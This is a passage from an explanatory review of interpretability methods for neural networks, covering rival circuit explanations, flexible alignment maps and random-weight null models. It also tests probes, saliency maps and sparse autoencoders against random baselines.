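They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method needed fewer active parts than transcoders to reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. Because the parts are pieces of the model's real weights, the team could use what it had learned to directly edit by hand the weights involved in predicting emotions. But the training search only approximates checking every combination, and the model is tiny compared with Claude.

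## Can incompatible explanations all pass the tests?

Passing a test is weak evidence for an explanation if an incompatible explanation passes too. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough evidence of the available kind would determine its value uniquely. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) list papers that refer to "the circuit" for a behaviour as though there could be only one.

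### Two pathways to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network small enough to check completely. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

The network returns its input, and either node alone would be enough to do this. This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more pathways can each produce the same behaviour on their own.

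A circuit here can contain neither node, A alone, B alone or both. We score it by setting any node outside the circuit to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. If the circuit is A alone, B becomes 0, so Y equals A, which equals X. B alone works for the same reason, and a circuit with both nodes leaves the network as it was. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always returns 0. So three circuits score perfectly, though each is a different account of which nodes play a part.

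Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that passes the tests. Here, that preference rules out the circuit with both nodes, which is the only complete one, and leaves a tie between A and B. No other preference for simplicity will break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Interventions on single nodes do break it. If we set A to 1, the network returns 1 whatever the input. The circuit with B alone has no working A, so it predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the circuits are wrong this often:

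| Question | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The circuit with both nodes is now the only one without errors.

The result of an intervention can also depend on its direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a comparison of two forms of activation patching. In *noising*, researchers copy a value from a corrupted run into a normal one and see whether the answer changes. In *denoising*, they copy a normal value into a corrupted run and see whether the answer recovers. If X = 1 is the normal run and X = 0 the corrupted one, noising either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other node still supplies the 1, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the output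 were "A and B" instead, noising either node would change the answer, but denoising only one wouldn't restore it. A researcher who doesn't know which structure the network has therefore needs to try both methods.

In this example we knew where to intervene. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, as with self-repair in language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding interventions that separate such pathways as an open problem.

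### Questions, candidates and errors

Whether the explanation was unique depended on the questions we asked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises this by describing any attempt to explain a network in terms of three choices. Researchers choose a distribution of questions about the network (μ), a class of admissible explanations (E) and a measure of error (D). The overall error of an explanation e is

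L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), for questions q drawn from μ

The best explanation is the one in the class E with the smallest error L. It is identifiable if no other explanation in E has an equally small error, except those that differ from it only in ways researchers have agreed to ignore. If even the best explanation has a large error, E doesn't suit the network.

Several scores that researchers already use fit this scheme:

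| Score | Questions | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which property does this input have? | Linear readings of the activations | Share of wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is ablated? | Subsets of the network | Difference between outputs |
| Interchange-intervention accuracy | What is the output after this swap? | Ways to match a program's variables to parts of the network | Share of wrong predictions |

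If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, researchers may be able to narrow the perfect explanations down to one by adding questions, but not by dropping them. They can also do so by considering fewer candidates, but then they have assumed part of the answer and should say so.

The scheme also helps separate overdetermination from *underspecification*, in which many explanations fit because the evidence constrains them too little. For example, the saliency map of the absolute-value network fits any network with the same outputs. Underspecification mainly affects saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, and the usual remedy is to narrow the class of explanations, for instance by allowing only simple probes. Overdetermination mainly affects ablation and circuit searches. Because the network contains several sufficient mechanisms in these cases, the remedy is to ask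 more questions, usually with more targeted interventions.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for rival explanations in networks small enough to list all the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A full explanation would specify the logic gates the network combines and the neurons that carry them out.

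The team searched in two ways, one starting from circuits and the other from algorithms. In the first, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. They found an average of about 536 complete readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In the second, they took only two candidate programs for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each program's variables under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each program.

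These totals probably overstate the disagreement. In another of the team's XOR networks, 4 of 56 candidate formulas matched perfectly. One of the four computes "not both" and "at least one" and requires both results to be true, while another computes "both" and "neither" and requires both results to be false. These two formulas use the same neurons but swap the meanings of 0 and 1, so a realist can fairly say they are the same explanation written in two ways.

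Some readings of a single circuit also differ only in situations that never arise. For example, one neuron receives "not both" and "neither" from the previous layer. It might compute "not both, or neither", or it might just copy "not both". These readings disagree only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true, which would require the circuit's two inputs to be both 1 and both 0 at the same time. An experimenter could force the two earlier neurons into that combination to see which reading holds, but the original test didn't include this step.

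Other disagreements are real. In that second network, the formula "at least one" matches either of two neurons in the first layer. Preferring sparse circuits still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to about 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because it left fewer neurons to spare. Language models are much larger than these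 networks, which suggests more explanations, but they also learn many tasks, which suggests fewer, so we can't simply extrapolate.

Méloux and colleagues did find many circuits in a somewhat larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### Rival circuits in language models

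Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search one group of neurons completely. In a demonstration by Goodfire, the open model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar" but switches to "Simba" when researchers remove 18 neurons. This inspired one such search, in which Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used three smaller models and questions with an intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in their activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This usually made the model favour the intermediate answer, while copying in the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

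Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the model's preference had four neurons in one model, and seven and eight in the others. Among the questions where all twelve neurons together changed the preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13 when it was more sure), though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

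Two separate subsets that each work may still belong to one mechanism, because the neurons' effects mostly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the preference by 1 point and it takes 5 points to change the answer. Then any five neurons will change it, including two groups of five that don't overlap. Yavuz's result does show that a successful intervention on a group doesn't make that group *the* mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about activation patching in general. Patching can show that changing some components is enough to shift the output, but not that those components are necessary or that changing others wouldn't also work.

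Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a better test can help decide between rival explanations. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a small model reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The neurons might store facts about the cities, or they might supply a constant that the model relies on, and either would explain this result. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied from question to question. This counts strongly against the idea that the neurons store facts about the cities.

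Researchers' own choices can also determine which circuit they find. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches on GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The task was again to work out which of two people receives something. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program generated a statement of each circuit's size and which layers held most of it. The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common one (41.1 per cent) located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next (28.5 per cent) located it mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

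The circuits came from different settings and didn't all pass one common test, so this isn't a pure case of non-identifiability. Part of the variation also came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at which layers they included, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed, against 38.2 per cent for random circuits. So the searches found something real about the network, but two competent analysts making reasonable choices could still easily have given different accounts of the same behaviour.

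### A map that fits any algorithm

Causal abstraction checks what happens when researchers swap the values of a program's variables, which makes it look like a stricter test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a way to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's workings. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers look for it with an *alignment map*, a reversible translation of a layer's activations into new coordinates, and swap those coordinates instead of individual neurons. Most researchers use linear maps, such as rotations, but the theory also allows non-linear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any alignment map is allowed, the test accepts almost any algorithm.

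The absolute-value network is a simple example. According to the "sign" explanation, the network records whether x is negative and, if so, flips its sign. This explanation failed the interchange test with the inputs −2 and 6, whose hidden activations are (0, 2) and (6, 0). For the two swaps that mixed the inputs, it predicted −6 and −2, but the network produced 8 and 0.

A more flexible map can make this false explanation pass. Suppose the map translates (6, 0) as "positive, 6" and (0, 2) as "negative, −2". Swapping the signs gives "negative, 6" and "positive, −2". No input produces these combinations, so we can choose any activations to represent them. We choose (−6, 0) for the first and (−2, 0) for the second. The network adds the two numbers and returns −6 and −2, as the false explanation predicts. The explanation now passes every swap because we chose the map to fit it, even though a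 ReLU neuron can't produce a negative value by itself.

A linear map could not have done this. Under a linear map, a swap only exchanges matching portions of the two activation lists, so their total stays the same. Since the output is the sum of the two neurons, the two mixed outputs must add up to 2 + 6 = 8. The correct explanation predicts 8 and 0, which have that total, but the sign explanation predicts −6 and −2, which add up to −8.

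Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

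There is then always an alignment map under which the algorithm passes every interchange test built from real inputs. Roughly, the activations identify the input, so the map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input and set the activations to produce the required answer.

The team showed that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used small neural networks as maps and tried to match a simple algorithm to the Pythia family of language models, on the task of predicting which of two people receives something. The algorithm checks the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible map, it matched even untrained models perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

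The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested a learned map on names that were not in its training examples, it failed. Testing on new inputs may therefore help tell a real match from a memorised one, although their maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. Some networks seem to store information in non-linear ways, so researchers who use only linear maps may miss a real mechanism. But if any map is allowed, they can confirm whatever explanation they like. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, but say there is no principled way to choose a compromise.

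### Does a flexible match explain anything?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem, arguing that on a loose enough definition a physical system implements almost any computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out that Sutter and colleagues have given a stronger version of this argument. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the conclusion. They hold that even a contrived map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone who had the map could control the network exactly as the algorithm implies. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

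Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation also lets us predict new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers are the same. If the child uses a general idea of sameness, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell up from down. We could not make such a prediction from a map that assigns meanings to activations one by one. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models behave on altered versions of a task.

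This is a better reason than convenience to favour simple maps, and it fits the failure on new names. But interventions are still needed. In the two-pathway network, A alone and B alone both predict the right output for every possible input, so no new input could distinguish them.

### Dormant pathways and divisible features

Linear maps can mislead as well. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions does not show where each variable is in a network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, 2023) describes a case that involves patching along a chosen direction in activation space.

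Three neurons are enough for an example. The first holds the input x, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, though the output would double any value it held. The third holds x and passes it on:

output = 2 × second + third

For x = 3 the activations are (3, 0, 3), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). We run the network on 3 and patch in the value from 5, but only along the direction that raises the first two neurons equally. The first neuron differs by 2 between the runs, and projecting this difference onto this direction adds 1 to both neurons. The activations become (4, 1, 3) and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

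The patch changes the answer exactly as if we had found where the network stores x. But the network normally sends x through the third neuron, which we never changed. The patch uses information from a neuron that has no effect on the output to activate a pathway that is otherwise dormant. We can detect the mistake by deleting the first two neurons, which leaves the network's normal output unchanged. Biderman and colleagues list the absence of dormant pathways among the unstated assumptions of activation patching.

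Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the network's behaviour, and so serve its purpose. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once both sides say what they want the explanation for. That seems right for someone who only wants to steer the output, but the explanation is still wrong about how the network reaches its answer when nobody interferes.

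Sparse autoencoders raise the question of whether a network has one unique set of features. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who use them usually assume, again without saying so, that the features are the network's own and don't divide into simpler ones. Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller ones had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and many features split into parts. For instance, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

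Larger sets are therefore more complete, but their features are often combinations of others. These features can still be useful, just as we can describe a town accurately by its streets or by its districts. But whether the network "has a feature for Einstein" depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, so a count of a network's features means little without that size.

### Two accounts of shuffling

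Researchers have sometimes disagreed about which algorithm a network uses, even when they could inspect all of it. One case involves *groups*, which are collections of operations where doing any two in sequence always has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group. Several teams trained small networks to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one and then the other.

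Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, multiply the matrices and compare the product with every possible answer. Dashiell Stander, Qinan Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that it sorts shuffles into *cosets*. A coset might contain all the shuffles that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle does that and the second moves the third card to the bottom, the combination moves the top card to the bottom. Enough facts like this determine the combined shuffle. Both papers reported experiments that supported their explanations.

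In *Towards a Unifying and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues re-examined the networks, found structure that the earlier accounts had missed, and combined those accounts into a fuller description. They tested this description by turning it into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. For shuffles of five cards, the proof was about three times faster than checking every case, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. This went a long way towards settling the dispute, though more than half of the networks fell short of that guarantee.

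The teams made progress by adopting a stricter standard, which neither earlier explanation met. It helped that the networks had only one hidden layer.

Checking whether two networks use the same algorithm may be easier than identifying the algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then compare activations. If one network's activations are at least as similar to the other network's as to those of its own variants, the two networks probably use the same algorithm. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the comparison can't tell the networks apart.

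They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built some to sort the list first and others to look for repeats by counting. All were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting designs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting designs.

On the task of predicting who receives something, the score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family of language models, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. But two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. The method also relies on other researchers' circuits to decide which parts of a language model are safe to alter, so any mistakes in those circuits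 carry over to it.

### When several explanations survive

Realists can answer much of this evidence by asking for better interventions. Setting single nodes identified both pathways in the small network, replacing values ruled out the idea that Yavuz's neurons stored facts about cities, and deletion exposed the dormant pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open the view that a network runs one particular algorithm, but argues that recovering that algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that more swaps alone can't provide this evidence, because every algorithm that gives the right outputs passes them all if any alignment map is allowed. Realists therefore also have to defend a limit on the maps.

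Simplicity and the other explanatory virtues can set such a limit by narrowing the class of candidate explanations, or favouring some of them, in advance. They work well against contrived maps, which need a separate entry for every case, but badly when the network has real redundancy, because the simplest circuit then leaves out half of what the network does.

Pragmatists can accept several explanations at once, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view of which questions to ask, but holds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error, the best explanation is a matter of fact. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them. For the two-pathway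 network, researchers with only the original test should report that either node is enough and that the evidence doesn't show which one the network uses.

This is a reasonable policy, and for many purposes any of the surviving explanations will do. But people often use an explanation for something the original test didn't cover. Suppose an engineer has read that A is the circuit and wants to stop the network from ever returning 1. The engineer would delete A, but the network would still return 1 through B.

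## Would the method also explain a network that has learned nothing?

Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm even to untrained language models when the maps were flexible enough. Researchers can check any method for this kind of failure by running it on a network that they know lacks the mechanism in question, such as the same network with random weights, and seeing whether the method still produces an explanation. This comparison system is called a *null model*. The dead salmon was a null model for brain scanning. Nobody can build a working brain with the usual anatomy and random connections, but researchers can make a neural network with random weights in seconds.

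### Ranking the real network among random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher first picks a *test statistic* T, a number that is higher when an explanation fits better. For a probe, T might be its accuracy on new examples. For a saliency map, it might be the correlation between the map's scores and the effects of really changing the input. The researcher calculates T for the real network and then repeats the whole analysis, including training a new probe, on B random networks. The p-value is

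p = (1 + number of random networks whose T is at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

The added 1s count the real network. If training made no difference to T, the real network would be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all B + 1 networks. Its chance of coming first would be 1 ÷ (B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks that is 1 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 it is 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 0.0099.

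The test is valid for any number of random networks, but a stricter threshold requires more of them. For example, testing each of 12 layers with the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 random networks.

We can try the test on the two-neuron network for absolute values. A probe can predict the sign of the input from the network's hidden neurons with perfect accuracy. But a ReLU neuron with any non-zero weight is active for only one sign, so the probe works just as well on 20 random copies, and p = (1 + 20) ÷ 21 = 1. If T instead measures how often the two neurons add up to the absolute value of the input, the random copies do worse than the trained network, and p falls to 0.048.

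### Saliency maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. At each stage they recalculated the saliency maps for the same photographs. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

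Plain *gradient* maps, which score each pixel by its effect on the output, differed between the trained network and the random one. Maps from GradCAM, which scores broad regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer, also differed. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, gave almost the same map for both networks, as did a method combining it with GradCAM. An engineer could not use such a map to find a fault in the weights, because it would look much the same whatever the weights were.

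In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of those images. The networks could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images they did no better than guessing. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as one might expect from a network that recognised digits.

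Other methods multiply the gradient by the input, exactly or approximately. Their maps still showed the bird after several stages, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals. For example, suppose five pixels have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, where 0 is background, and the trained network's gradient is 0.5, −1, 2, 1, −0.3. The products are 0, 0, 2, 1, 0. A random gradient of −1, 0.7, −0.5, −2, 1 gives 0, 0, −0.5, −2, 0. The same two pixels stand out in both maps because the product at a background pixel is zero whatever the gradient is.

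Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures. This is partly because of the architecture. Even in a single layer of random filters, the ReLU neurons switch on and off in a different pattern at an edge than in a uniform area, so edges appear in the map.

Researchers soon began designing methods to pass these checks, as in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradient unmodified is sensitive to random weights, but that results can depend on how one randomises them. The check is now fairly routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps change when the weights do, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the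 model sees". But passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, which any explanation of what the network learned must do. A program that scattered dots over the image, using the weights to seed its random numbers, would also pass.

### Probes with meaningless labels

With probes, the worry is that the probe itself may have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by randomising the labels instead of the network. Their probes read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real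 task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 neurons can learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because a probe can identify individual words more easily from that layer.

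The control task has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve it by returning each word's label from the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probed model has random weights. The control score therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, and a layer may score lower on selectivity just because it keeps words distinct. Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes in their 2026 review. Control tasks are a reasonable guard against overly powerful probes, but they were not designed to show what a network gained from training.

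### What does training add?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses that question with random networks. Its first experiment used linear probes to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probes used activations from BERT, an early language model from Google, averaged over each sentence. The null model was 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies, although the gap widened in the later layers.

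Such a probe can work on a random network even though the network doesn't represent sentiment. The network still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of numbers, so the average over a sentence keeps traces of its words. A probe trained on labelled reviews can presumably learn to associate the pattern for "dreadful" with negative ones. BERT may have learned a good deal about sentiment, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it did.

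The second experiment used probes for parts of speech. The probes did well compared with always guessing the most common label, but their advantage shrank substantially when the baseline was 100 random networks. Only BERT's middle layers stayed significantly ahead. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it is already present in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the network's input, and survives a pass through random layers. The middle layers show an increase over that starting point.

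The third experiment re-examined evidence that language models contain a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M, a small open model. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions accounted for. The null model kept Pythia's trained embeddings but had randomised layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. R² fell to about 0.38 after the random layers, and was slightly higher after the trained layers than after the random ones. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null.

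Pythia's layers do add geographical structure, but much less than the raw score suggests. The 0.45 also reflects training, since training produced the embeddings. This null model is right for testing whether the layers work out where places are. A test of whether Pythia had learned any geography at all would need to randomise the embeddings as well.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

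Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. In one version they replaced every weight with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the originals. In another they kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

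They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder automatically. First, a language model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it. Then a language model is given passages with certain words marked and judges, from the description, whether those words are the ones that activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with noise scored near chance, so real text affected the score more than training did.

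The explanation may be that text is already sparse, since any particular topic or word is absent from most passages. Suppose an input x is a combination of a few active properties. We can write this as x = Dz, where z lists how active each property is and D holds a direction for each. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few properties are active but in new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that small random networks make their inputs look sparser, but leave open which effect matters more.

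The randomised models' features were less interesting, however. Heap and colleagues used *entropy* to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has log₂(8) = 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low. A description such as "the word *file*" is easy to write and apply, so features that respond to a single word get high scores.

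The paper caused some alarm when it first appeared, under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one contributor summarised the replies of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. The contributor was unsurprised that autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

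The first reply is fair, and the paper's new title reflects much the same point. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, go further by proposing to score features without written descriptions, because the usual scores don't separate the quality of a description from the interpretability of the feature. The second point seems more worrying than reassuring. If an autoencoder would also find a feature for legal text in a random network, finding one in a trained network is little evidence of what that network learned to do.

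Heap and colleagues also report evidence on the other side. They cite an earlier study of one-layer language models in which these scores did separate trained from random networks, and in their own smallest models the randomised versions scored relatively low. They also cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on games than in random ones. Chess may be a better test because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the input.

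### Autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used trained language models and partly random autoencoders.

They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 of 3,200 features. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. The best type recovered 43 per cent of the true features, and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. An autoencoder with 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space can approximate most data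 points fairly closely with some combination of 20, whether or not it is the right one.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with baselines that had one part fully or partly frozen at random values. Most of the activations came from the open model Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder's *encoder* determines when each feature is active, and its *decoder* holds each feature's direction. One baseline had a frozen encoder and another a frozen decoder. In the third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

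The best baselines came close to the trained autoencoders on three common measures. On interpretability, scored with written descriptions much as before, the baselines reached 0.87 and the autoencoders 0.90. On probing, which tests how well the single best feature identifies something like a person's profession, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. An edit might copy feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris", and it succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

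Each of these figures comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. For one common type of autoencoder, the full results show that no single baseline kept up everywhere:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

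Across all the models and layers tested, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is therefore a little strong.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. But raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

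The frozen encoder's results are harder to dismiss, because what each feature responds to is set at random, apart from a learned threshold. Its probing score of 0.64 is well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and roughly 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues think size accounts for much of the probing result, because among 73,728 features, some will match a given concept by chance, like the salmon's voxels. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

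### Can the benchmarks tell good from bad?

A near tie between trained and random autoencoders could mean that training achieves little, or that the tests are too crude to detect what it achieves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing sparse autoencoders.

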